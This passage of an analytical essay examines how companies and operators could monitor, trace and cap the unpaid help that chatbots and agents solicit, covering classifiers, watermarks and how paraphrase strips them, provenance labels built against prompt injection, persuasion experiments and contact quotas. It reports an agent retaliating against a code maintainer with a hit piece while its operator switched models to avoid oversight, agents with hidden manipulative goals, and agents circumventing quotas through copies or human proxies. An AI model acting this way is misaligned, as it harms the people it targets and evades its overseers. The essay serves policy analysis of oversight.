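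Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on whether a false alarm rate of 1% is realistic. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, they had a model label 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, which leaves 12 and 51 false alarms. The logs contain 4,761 conversations, so at most 0.25% of them had a false alarm for suicidal thoughts and at most 1.1% had one for violent thoughts.

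Ordinary chats about soup would presumably produce fewer false alarms than these logs, which were full of distressing material. But a suicidal message is probably easier to recognize than a request whose meaning depends on who started the project. The researchers also set a strict threshold for these two labels, which reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more real cases.

The false alarm rate matters much more here than the share of real cases caught. Catching all 100 real cases would add only 10 correct flags, while lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would cut the number of false flags from 9,999 to about 100.

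### What a second review adds and costs

A company can have a stronger model reread the flagged conversations. The table assumes that each reviewer confirms 90% of the real cases it sees and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest.

| Stage | Real cases left | False cases left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first classifier | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
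| After a second review | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| After a third review | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The table is too optimistic because it treats the reviewers' mistakes as unrelated. If Ben and the chatbot are writing a novel in which an AI recruits followers, every model that reads the conversation may wrongly flag it. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision to get their model to tell roleplay from sincere statements. If the second reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 1,000 false flags remain and only 7.5% of the remaining flags are real.

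Each review also misses some real cases. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the small model filtered out about 93% of the conversations before they reached the larger one. In a separate test, it excluded about 12% of the conversations in which the larger model would have found a moderate or severe problem. That test doesn't measure how many cases both models missed.

Human reviewers are much more expensive. At ten minutes per conversation, they would need about 1,680 hours to read all 10,089 conversations flagged by the first classifier. If the 90 real cases involve half an hour of work each, the reviewers would find 45 hours of volunteer labor. They could instead read only the 181 conversations left after the second review, but they would still need 30 hours to find about 40 hours of labor.

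### Help that never appears in the conversation

Even a perfect classifier would miss work that never appears in the company's records. For example, a user might print a chatbot's essay, pin it up in a library and never mention it. If the user posts the essay online, a watermark in the text might help someone trace it, but the chat alone would not reveal the posting.

Monitoring can also miss help when the person does the work on another company's service. Suppose one company's chatbot persuades Ben to build a website, and he builds it with help from another company's chatbot. The first company has a record of the request but not the work. The second has a record of the work but can't distinguish Ben from Ana, who wanted a website all along. Neither company would count his ten hours toward a cap unless they compared his chats.

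Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a user who runs one at home has the only copy of the conversation. Lopez found that users fairly often moved their personas between companies' models, and monitoring would give them another reason to move. A company's count of volunteer labor might then fall while the same people continued the same work elsewhere.

Surveys could fill some of these gaps. A joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI combined an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of users. A company could also ask a random sample of users how much time they had spent doing what its chatbot asked. If people reported four hours for every hour that the monitor found, the company could multiply its total by four. But people forget, some would be embarrassed to answer, and the company couldn't use the average to work out what Ben did.

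### Agents that ask by email

Monitoring is easier when an agent asks for help by email. The agent sends each message through a tool call, and its software can log the call along with the recipient, time and text, so nobody has to search through large numbers of chats to find the requests.

The base-rate problem largely disappears too. If 2,000 of ColonistOne's 2,150 emails were solicitations, the classifier from the earlier example would catch 1,800 of them and wrongly flag one or two of the other 150. An operator could even skip the classifier and treat every email to a stranger as a request.

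The replies come back to the same account, so the operator can also read much of the help the agent received. One person could read 60 replies in three hours, at three minutes each. The operator still wouldn't know how long the researchers had spent on them, but the agent could ask when it thanked them. Some would answer, and the hydrologist might mention that she had also consulted a colleague.

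Monitoring works less well for an agent with a general-purpose web browser. If the agent posts an appeal on a forum, the log may show only typing and a click, and the replies may appear on a page the agent never reopens. If someone phones the charity with advice, the email account will have no record of the call. An operator who wants a reliable count could require the agent to send all its messages through tools that record the full text.

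### Privacy and the limits of totals

The privacy objection is strongest for chatbots. The people most likely to do a lot of work for a persona may also confide in it as a partner or therapist. Most of them are doing nothing wrong, and it seems intrusive to search their conversations for evidence of hours spent building websites. Monitoring email raises a related problem, because the hydrologist never agreed to let the charity analyze how she spends her time.

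A common reply is that the company needs only aggregate statistics. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description includes private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that remained. But these protections are not perfect, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

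The company could estimate the total number of real cases by having people read a random 1,000 of the 10,089 flagged conversations, with names removed. They should find about 9 real cases, though by chance they might find as few as 4 or as many as 15. Scaled up to all the flags, those counts give a range of 40 to 150 real cases. The estimate is rough, but good enough for the company to notice if a new model led to ten times as much volunteer labor as the old one.

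An estimate of total help isn't enough to enforce a cap on one agent. Suppose a company hosts 1,000 agents, each with a cap of 10 hours of human help a month, and estimates that they received 500 hours in total, an average of half an hour each. Every agent might be well within its cap, or one agent might have received 400 hours. The company can't halt that agent without knowing which one it is. Clio's privacy rules would make the agent harder to find, because they discard groups with few accounts, and an agent with one very devoted helper may form such a group.

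When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it doesn't apply the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check that it uses for research, and it can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff can see these results. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based solely on Clio's groups, partly because of the risk of false positives. A ledger that halted agents automatically would need a much more reliable classifier or a human check before each halt.

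Software could instead keep a running total of the hours people spend helping each agent and delete the conversations, so that no employee ever read them. But if an agent had only one user, the total would still reveal how long that person had spent helping it. And if the user or the operator disputed the total, nobody could check it. The company could keep the conversations long enough to allow an appeal, but it would then be storing them until the appeal period ended.

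Totals would be enough to enforce a cap across all of a model's users. If the estimated hours of help exceeded the cap, the company could retrain the model to make fewer requests. It wouldn't have to identify any user, but the retraining would affect every agent that runs on the model, including those that had never asked for help.

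## Tracing outputs back to the AI

Another way to find unpaid help is to look for what it produced. If Ben posts a chatbot's essay on a forum, someone could find the post even if he never mentions it in a chat.

People can help an AI by distributing its output, as Ben does when he shows other people something it wrote, or by contributing to that output, as the hydrologist does when her advice becomes part of what the AI is making. Most tracing tools deal with distribution. Their designers wanted to show readers that a machine had produced something, which is easier than measuring how much work people did for the machine.

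### How a text watermark works

A language model often has several good choices for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally the model picks one using a random number. A watermarked model instead uses a number calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

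Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which was developed at Google DeepMind. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which picks each word by a kind of tournament. In a simplified version with one round, a key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next word, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidates from its usual probabilities, and the one with the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, with fresh scores in each.

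Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time the model draws the same word twice, and the winner has a 1/2 chance of scoring 1. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, which gives a 3/4 chance. The average score is therefore

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.625,

compared with 0.5 for text written without the key.

A detector recalculates the scores and averages them over the text. If a text has 20 choices like this one, chance typically moves the average by about 0.11, so a difference of 0.125 is weak evidence. With 200 such choices, chance moves it by only about 0.035, and the difference is easy to see. But for many words, the model has no real choice. After "2 + 2 =", it will draw "4" both times, and the score will average 0.5 with or without the key. The watermark is therefore weak in short texts, in plain statements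 of fact and in most computer code.

### How often a detector finds the mark

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, it caught 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens (about 150 words) and 56% to 59% at 400 tokens. The detector did barely better than chance on code, where 25% to 31% of samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

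The versions that companies actually use may do better or worse. Nobody outside the companies can check, because they haven't disclosed their settings.

Rewriting a text removes much of the watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) used a small model to paraphrase watermarked texts. The SynthID detector had recognized only six of the 30 originals, and 58 of the 59 paraphrases of those six no longer triggered it. The small number of source texts limits this evidence. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, in which moderate paraphrasing cut detection from 99.8% to 49.8%. In *SAMark* (2026), detection of SynthID fell from 23.8% to 10.4% as the attacks became stronger.

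These rates vary so much partly because the researchers used different models, text lengths and detector settings. But the researchers agree that paraphrasing greatly weakens the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that translation also defeats it. However, if Ben asks Claude to translate the essay, the translation carries a new watermark, because Claude chose every word of it.

### Why a count of posts is not a count of hours

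Suppose a chatbot's users post 1,000 of its essays online, 600 unchanged and 400 rewritten in their own words. If a detector finds 80% of the unchanged essays and 20% of the rewritten ones, it counts 480 + 80 = 560.

The company can't easily correct this figure, because it doesn't know how many users rewrote their posts. A count of 560 would imply 700 posts if no users rewrote theirs, and 2,800 if all of them did.

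The hours are further off. Say that pasting an essay takes one minute and rewriting it takes fifteen.

| | Posts | Posts detected | Hours of work | Hours behind the detected posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted unchanged | 600 | 480 | 10 | 8 |
| Rewritten | 400 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 110 | 28 |

The detector finds 56% of the posts but only 25% of the hours. Rewriting takes effort and also removes the watermark, so the detector tends to miss the people who put in the most work. A company could also overcount hours if it counted a minute for each unchanged essay, because one user with a simple program could paste all 600 in a few minutes.

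The detector also flags posts that have nothing to do with volunteer labor. Suppose the same forum has 5,000 posts from people who used the chatbot for their own purposes, such as drafting a complaint about a landlord. A detector that finds 80% of these would add 4,000 of them to the count. Only 560 of the 4,560 flagged posts, or 12%, would then be help for the AI. The detector would be correct that the chatbot wrote the other 4,000, but it can't tell whether the chatbot talked someone into posting or the person had the idea themselves.

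### A mark for the model, not for the agent

Charging a post to an agent's ledger requires knowing which agent wrote it. Anthropic states that its watermark can't be traced to a person, an organization or a chat. The published SynthID-Text method doesn't carry that information either. A detector could therefore show that Claude was probably involved in writing a post, but not which of the many agents and personas running on Claude produced it.

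Whether a watermark identifies the customer is a design choice. Nemecek and colleagues describe watermarks that carry a short message, such as an account number. A company could also give each customer a separate key and check which one matches. Either method would make the watermark much more useful for enforcing caps and for finding out who wrote an anonymous post. Critics of Claude's watermark already suspected that it identified customers, and no outside test can prove that it doesn't.

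A simpler way for an operator to trace one agent is to keep a copy of everything the agent writes and search the web for matches. Dathathri and colleagues note that storing all of a model's output for this purpose would raise privacy problems, but the bog charity would only need to keep a folder of its agent's drafts. The search would find text pasted on public pages, and the charity would know that its agent had written it.

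Files can carry a more definite mark, called a content credential. Under the C2PA industry standard, software that creates an image can attach this note to the file's metadata. The note records how the file was made and includes a digital fingerprint of its contents. The software signs the note with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the image or the note, the check fails.

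A valid credential is much stronger evidence than a high average score on some word choices, but it is easier to lose. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, converting the file, resaving it or taking a screenshot can strip the metadata. Ben might do any of these without meaning to hide anything. Like the watermark, Claude's credential shows only that Claude was involved.

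### What European law requires

Companies are adding these marks largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to give systems on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. That extension has ended, so the duty covers old and new systems. Companies don't have to mark anything their systems produced before August 2.

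Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), much volunteer labor falls outside Article 50. The company must mark the essay, but Ben can post it without a label because the Act's duties for people who use AI don't apply to someone acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. His readers aren't interacting directly with the AI, because they got the text from him. Computer code is exempt from marking, as are an agent's clicks and web requests.

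The Commission also considers that marking is about how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator to mark content. A company that put account numbers in its watermark to count volunteer labor would have trouble reconciling that with the guidelines.

The Commission goes further for agents, saying that any agent that might deal with people should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If agents did this reliably, it would be more useful for a ledger than any watermark.

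### Agents whose operators nobody could find

An agent identifier links a message to the agent that sent it and to the operator responsible. In one possible design, a trusted organization checks who the operator is and issues the agent a digital certificate. The agent's software signs every message, and the recipient's software checks the signature. The Commission suggests that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could hold such certificates.

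With identifiers, a forum could count how many answers its members had given each agent, and a regulator could add up the help given to ten agents with the same operator. This would capture some of the help that agents receive, which watermarks miss entirely. Identifiers wouldn't measure the hours people spend helping, but the hydrologist would know where to report hers.

A case from 2026 shows how hard tracing is without identifiers. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent published an article attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer writes that the operator came forward six days later but stayed anonymous. The operator said the agent had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was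 doing. A watermark from one company would have covered only the text its own model wrote.

The maintainer had much weaker clues. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break, and its posts used straight apostrophes where the operator's used curly ones. He put the odds at 75% that the agent had written the article without instructions, 20% that the operator had directed it and 5% that there was no agent at all. Anyone trying to attribute human help to this agent would have faced the same uncertainty. They could count the people who reviewed its code, because the comments are public. But no outsider could tell whether the operator had other agents collecting reviews elsewhere, or be sure that an AI was receiving the help.

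Yue's agent was more open and said in its email to Shevlin that it was Claude Sonnet, but Fast Company reports that Yue took most of a month to come forward. Anthropic could presumably have searched its records for the email. Shevlin couldn't, and the model's name didn't help identify Yue, since a great many people use Claude.

In both cases the operator chose to come forward and was not traced. Operators who never come forward don't appear in a list like this, so the typical case may be harder to trace. Identifiers would help only if operators used them, and anonymous operators have the least reason to. Websites and email services could turn away agents that have no certificate, but an agent that posts through an ordinary account looks like any other user. A persona's user is an ordinary user posting under her own name, so her posts would carry no agent identifier.

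### Labels that follow advice into the agent's work

Tracing human advice into the agent needs a different tool, because the hydrologist wrote her comments herself and they carry no AI watermark. The charity wants to know where her advice went after the agent read it.

Security researchers have built something close to this to defend against prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward the charity's mailing list. Two designs from 2025 label data by its source: CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, and FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft.

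In CaMeL, one model receives only the principal's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which can't use any tools, extracts facts from untrusted text such as emails. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from, and anything computed from that data inherits the record. Before the agent acts, the software checks the records against rules, which might forbid sending the mailing list to an address that came from a stranger's email. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and a result that combines several pieces of data takes the strictest of their labels.

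The same labels could record unpaid help. When the hydrologist's comments arrive, the software could check her address against the charity's payments, find no match, and label the comments "unpaid person". If the agent takes the new position of the main dam from her comments, that position keeps the label, and so does the map drawn from it. The charity could then see which parts of the plan depended on free advice. If the agent saved her correction in its memory, the label could stay with it and appear in a different plan six months later.

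Labels can spread to text that the labeled source didn't influence. Suppose the plan has 20 chapters and the hydrologist's advice affects one. If the agent reads her whole email and then rewrites the plan, the software can't determine which sentences she influenced, so it has to label all 20 chapters. This is tolerable for security, since treating safe data as suspect only makes the agent more cautious, but it is a serious mistake in a ledger because it makes two hours of advice look like the source of the whole plan. CaMeL's approach of extracting one fact at a time would keep the label on one chapter, but the agent would lose her explanation of why the dam was wrong, which might have improved the other 19.

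A label also doesn't measure effort, so it would be the same for a two-hour review and a two-line reply. It would miss the colleague who told the hydrologist about peat depth, because his advice came from her address.

Labels would be more useful for estimating what the help was worth to the agent. To rerun the agent without the hydrologist's advice, the charity has to know what to remove, which would be hard without labels once the advice was in the agent's memory. Nobody seems to have used CaMeL or FIDES for this.

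### Help that leaves no mark

One objection is that much of the most useful help carries no watermark, credential or label to trace. The hydrologist might phone the charity to say that the dam is in the wrong place, or mention the project to a friend at the council, who then speeds up its permit.

The objection is right about the favor, but the phone call may leave a detectable gap in the plan's sources. Accountants look for similar gaps when they check a warehouse for goods that have no invoice. An operator could require its agent to give a source for every fact in a plan. If the bog plan relied on 30 facts about the site, the agent might trace 22 to published documents and 5 to emails, leaving 3 with no source. One of those might be what the hydrologist said on the phone, typed in by a member of staff. The charity could then ask who had supplied it. These checks would take staff time, partly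 because some gaps would turn out to be the model's general knowledge or things it had made up, but they would also be worth doing for other reasons.

The faster permit leaves no such gap, because nothing the friend did becomes part of the plan. The charity sees only that the council was unusually quick, and the friend may not think of the favor as help for an AI. If the agent asked the hydrologist to put in a word at the council, that request is probably the only part the charity could count.

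## Limiting how well and how often an AI may ask

The charity could avoid much of this detective work by limiting the agent's requests before anyone answers them. If the operator could put a ceiling on each factor in the earlier formula for hours of help, then

hours of help ≤ n × r × t,

where n is the most people the agent may contact, r is the highest possible helping rate and t is the most time a helper gives on average. With 1,500 people a month, a rate of 2% and half an hour each, the ceiling is 15 hours.

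But the operator fully controls only the first factor. Software can block an email, but it can't limit how much help the recipients give. Even if the operator were sure that each helper would give half an hour, it could only guarantee that the total would not exceed 750 hours, which is what all 1,500 people would give if they helped. The figure of 15 hours is only a forecast, and it depends heavily on the helping rate, which developers might hope to hold down by making their AI less persuasive.

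### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with language models about 707 political issues. The models argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Giving the models personal details about the participants added less than half a point on average.

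Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. A developer could therefore make a model less persuasive without making it smaller.

Enforcing accuracy probably wouldn't make an AI's requests less persuasive. When researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The more persuasive versions of the models made more false claims, but this looks like a by-product of making so many claims. Another model, a version of GPT-4o, was accurate 62% of the time when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

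Making the AI slower and briefer had a clearer effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. Even after the debaters had practiced against the AI that beat them, it moved opinions about 4 points further than they did. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and delayed each one by a minute and a half, its lead disappeared, and it lost a little under a third of its total effect. A chatbot company could impose such limits, though its users would hate them. The delay would not matter for an email that the hydrologist opens the next morning.

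An AI agent's tactics may influence people less than its goals do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems with one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with a neutral assistant, an agent with a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, or an agent with both that goal and a list of psychological tactics. On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone and 41.5% with the goal and the tactics. On financial problems, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative agent. (The paper reports both 35.8% and 28.3% for the neutral assistant.) These results suggest that removing the hidden goal would have protected participants, while removing only the list of tactics would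 not. However, the choices had no real consequences for participants, so the trial can't show how many would have acted on them.

### From changed minds to signatures

The hydrologist could agree that the dam is in the wrong place and still delete the email, so it matters whether an AI can change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this with 14,779 British adults. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a real petition, on subjects that ranged from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs, while a control group chatted with it about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering a name and an email address on a separate website. The persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first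 experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also included a task closer to unpaid work. Participants could click on the screen up to 100 times, and each click earned three pence for the organization behind the petition. The persuasive chatbot got many more people to sign, but those who had talked with it made only 2.3 more clicks on average, worth about seven pence. The difference in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

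The AI's effect on people's opinions was a poor guide to its effect on whether they signed. The correlation between the two was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few cases, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But giving people facts about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, against 23.7 for the best strategy, so the choice of strategy mattered much less than having the conversation.

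The chats mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. An agent seeking help would therefore benefit from looking for people who already care about bogs.

People also give money when an AI asks. In the last of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, so an agent would have to keep asking to get continuing support.

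An AI that isn't trying to raise money may have no such effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They told ChatGPT to advise some of the participants and didn't ask it to seek donations. On average, people offered the charity £25.80 after discussing the split with ChatGPT, £28.30 after discussing it with another participant and £30.40 without discussing it, but these differences could be due to chance. People still rated ChatGPT's advice as far more convincing than the other participants' advice.

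These experiments suggest that an AI can get many more people to do something quick. They provide little evidence about larger requests, such as the hydrologist's two hours, because none of them involved asking anyone for an afternoon of work.

### How much help remains without the skill

Suppose 2% of strangers help when an agent asks plainly, and 3% help when it asks skillfully. If a developer removed all of the agent's skill at asking, it would still have two-thirds of its helpers.

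This is compatible with the large effects on petitions. Researchers pay their participants to have the conversation, but an agent's emails go to people who can ignore them. If only 5% of recipients engage with the agent, and skill raises the share of that group who help from 40% to 60%, the share of all recipients who help rises from 2% to 3%.

More generally, if plain requests get help at rate r₀ and skillful ones at rate r₁, limiting an AI to plain requests removes a share 1 − r₀/r₁ of its helpers. Two real experiments give a rough range for this share.

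Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the part about public policy, some people read cards that argued mostly for one side, while others chatted with the model, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. Afterwards, 33.6% of the card readers were willing to sign a petition. Among those who chatted with the model, the figure was 38.8%, or 40.3% when the researchers had also told it to use manipulative tactics. Those instructions raised the share of messages containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the difference in willingness to sign was small enough to be chance. (The petitions were fictitious, which participants learned only later.)

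Freedman and Fraser's study from the 1960s found a much larger effect. According to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), they made a large request of 156 housewives. Among those who had first answered a few questions about household soaps, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who received only the large request.

| Comparison | Rate without the technique | Rate with it | Share of help lost without it |
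|---|---|---|---|
| Invented email example | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| Cards or a manipulative AI, from Akbulut and colleagues | 33.6% | 40.3% | 17% |
| Small request first, from Freedman and Fraser | 22.2% | 52.8% | 58% |

The second row probably understates what persuasion adds, since the cards were persuasive too. The third row shows that technique can matter a great deal when the asker has time to start with a small request, as a chatbot does with a regular user but an agent that sends one email to a stranger does not.

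People tend to underestimate how likely others are to agree to a direct request, by as much as half in Flynn and Lake's *If you need help, just ask* (2008). In *For a Dollar, Would You…?*, Bohns, Newark and Xu (2016) had each student get three strangers to fill in a short questionnaire. The students expected to ask about ten people but needed to ask only 4.25 on average. Students in another group offered each stranger a dollar and needed to ask 4.29. The offer didn't make strangers more likely to agree, but a ledger would record three dollars for each student in the second group and nothing for those in the first.

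Bohns and colleagues' students found it just as easy to get a less respectable favor. They had to ask about six people to find three who would write "pickle" in what looked like a library book. The researchers attribute this to people finding it awkward to refuse. A developer can't train the people an AI asks to feel less awkward, though refusing is easier by email.

### What safety rules restrict

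AI companies' safety frameworks address persuasion that could do serious damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing models for severe risks, originally tracked persuasion as one of its categories. The April 2025 version dropped that category and left persuasion to other measures, such as the company's rules on political campaigning. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro.

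European rules also focus on harm. Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

Those 2025 frameworks and the code do not limit how many people an AI may ask for help. An agent that asked as honestly as the bog agent did could follow all their rules on manipulation and still collect free advice from thousands of people.

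### Fifty emails a day

A contact quota limits how many people an agent may approach in a given time. ColonistOne's limit of 50 emails a day is an example, and the charity could set the same limit for its own agent.

In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), students asked strangers at their university to fill in a 44-item questionnaire without pay. In person, 71.5% agreed, compared with about 2.1% by email. At the email rate, 50 emails a day would bring in about one helper a day. If each gave half an hour, the agent would receive about 16 hours of help a month, worth roughly $570 at the average American value of volunteer time, $36.14 an hour. That is more than five times the bog agent's monthly budget. To keep the value of the help below $100, the charity would have to cut the quota to about nine emails a day.

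This estimate is rough because only about four people out of 190 agreed by email, so the true rate could easily be half or double. A second experiment suggests that some groups are far more willing. The researchers emailed 210 students who had already signed up to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar. Only 44 filled it in, but about a third of those also agreed to proofread a document without pay, which is 7% of everyone emailed. At that rate, a quota of 50 would allow more than 50 hours of help a month.

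The charity would also have to decide what to count. A quota on messages would let the agent reach thousands of people with one post on a busy forum, while a quota on people would let it write to the same hydrologist every morning. Asking again may well work. Newark, who studies requests for help, suspected that people are often wrong to assume that someone who has refused once will refuse again. The safest rule would count each recipient every time the agent contacts them and require permission for public appeals.

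A tighter quota also gives the agent a reason to choose recipients more carefully. Suppose that in a day it writes to 10 bog specialists, 6% of whom help, and 40 other scientists, 1% of whom help. It can expect one helper, since 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If the charity cuts the quota to 10, the agent can write only to the specialists. It then sends 80% fewer emails but can expect only 40% less help. The help that remains is probably the most valuable, and the specialists receive as much mail as before.

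The agent could also get around the quota by having one person ask others on its behalf. At the rates in Roghanizad and Bohns' first experiment, a volunteer who asked ten people face to face would find about seven helpers, though perhaps fewer if people learned that the favor was for an AI. The agent would need to send about 340 emails to find seven, almost a week's quota. So the quota should also cover requests the agent makes through its helpers, although the charity may never find out about them.

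### Copied agents and chatbot users

A quota for each agent does little if anyone can copy the agent. Twenty copies that can each send 50 emails a day can contact 1,000 people a day. If 2.1% of those people each gave half an hour, the copies would receive about 315 hours of help a month. The obvious remedy is to make all of an operator's agents share one quota, as agents under Ye and Tan's conservation law share one budget of tokens.

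A shared quota works if somebody knows which agents belong to the same operator. An email company could enforce one for each account, but an operator could open accounts with several companies.

Even honest operators can together overwhelm people with requests. If each of the 77,508 agents on iLands sent 50 emails a day, the total would be almost 3.9 million, and a philosopher of AI consciousness could receive hundreds without any agent exceeding its limit. A platform could also limit how many emails each person receives, for example to one a week from all its agents combined. That would protect the philosopher's inbox better than any limit on a single agent, but it would not limit the total help much, because the agents could write to other people.

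A quota on outgoing messages would not count the favors a chatbot asks of its users, because they come to it. Suppose a chatbot with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asked one user in a thousand for a favor each week, 2% of those asked helped, and each helper gave half an hour. The chatbot would receive 8,000 hours of help a week.

The company could instead limit how often the model asks each user for help, but with 800 million users, even one small favor each per year adds up to a lot. It would do better to train the model not to seek help for its own projects at all. But that is a rule about the model's goals, so unlike a resource cap, it works only if the training succeeds.

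### Whom an agent may ask and what it must tell them

A stricter rule would let an agent ask only its principals for help. The bog agent would tell the charity's director that it needed advice on dams, and she could write to the hydrologist herself. The agent would then have perhaps five people to ask instead of forty, and a person with authority over the budget would decide whether to seek outside help.

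However, the director would have to do more work, and she might pass on the agent's draft unread. The charity could instead let the agent write the emails but require her to approve each batch. Approving 40 similar emails might take her five minutes, which seems reasonable for a request that could take up hours of other people's time. The rule achieves almost nothing when applied to a chatbot, because Ben is one of its principals.

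Under mandatory disclosure, the agent could write to anyone as long as it said that it was an AI and who it was working for. People could then make an informed choice, and the disclosure would help the charity's reputation if a recipient complained. Disclosure may not reduce help much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, everyone who talked with ChatGPT knew that it was an AI, and they still trusted it more than people trusted a human adviser. Disclosure might even attract some helpers, as it did Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the AI Village agents' event partly out of curiosity.

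A more useful disclosure would give recipients information that could change their minds about helping. The bog agent could say that it had written to 39 other hydrologists and had already received six replies. Some recipients would then decide that their help wasn't needed, which would spare them some duplicated work.

The charity could also stop the agent from contacting strangers by taking away its email account and its web browser, which it could otherwise use to post appeals online. Then n is zero, and neither the agent's charm nor the strangers' generosity matters. This is probably the right choice for an agent that reconciles invoices, which would lose nothing, but the bog agent would lose the advice that got its dam moved.

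### Limiting the hours from each helper

The third factor, the time each helper gives, is the hardest to limit directly. An agent can ask people to spend no more than ten minutes, but the hydrologist may find the draft interesting and keep going. The operator can more easily limit how many messages the agent sends. If the agent is allowed only one request and one reply to each person a month, few people will become regular assistants.

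A limit on growing requests would be especially useful because it affects both the hours and the helping rate. In Freedman and Fraser's experiment, the small favor made people more willing to do the large one. One strategy in Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' petition experiments, which led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to a pledge, raised signing by 20.6 points. Ben's chatbot might begin by asking him to post one essay and end by suggesting a website. A company could train the chatbot never to ask for a larger favor after a smaller one, although this would require some memory of the first favor.

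Such limits are awkward when the helper wants to continue. If a hydrologist offered to review the next draft, it would be rude and wasteful for the agent to stop answering her. The agent could instead pass her offer to the charity's director. If the director accepted, the hydrologist would become the charity's volunteer, and the director would know how much the plan depended on her.

### The cost to health advice, teaching and fundraising

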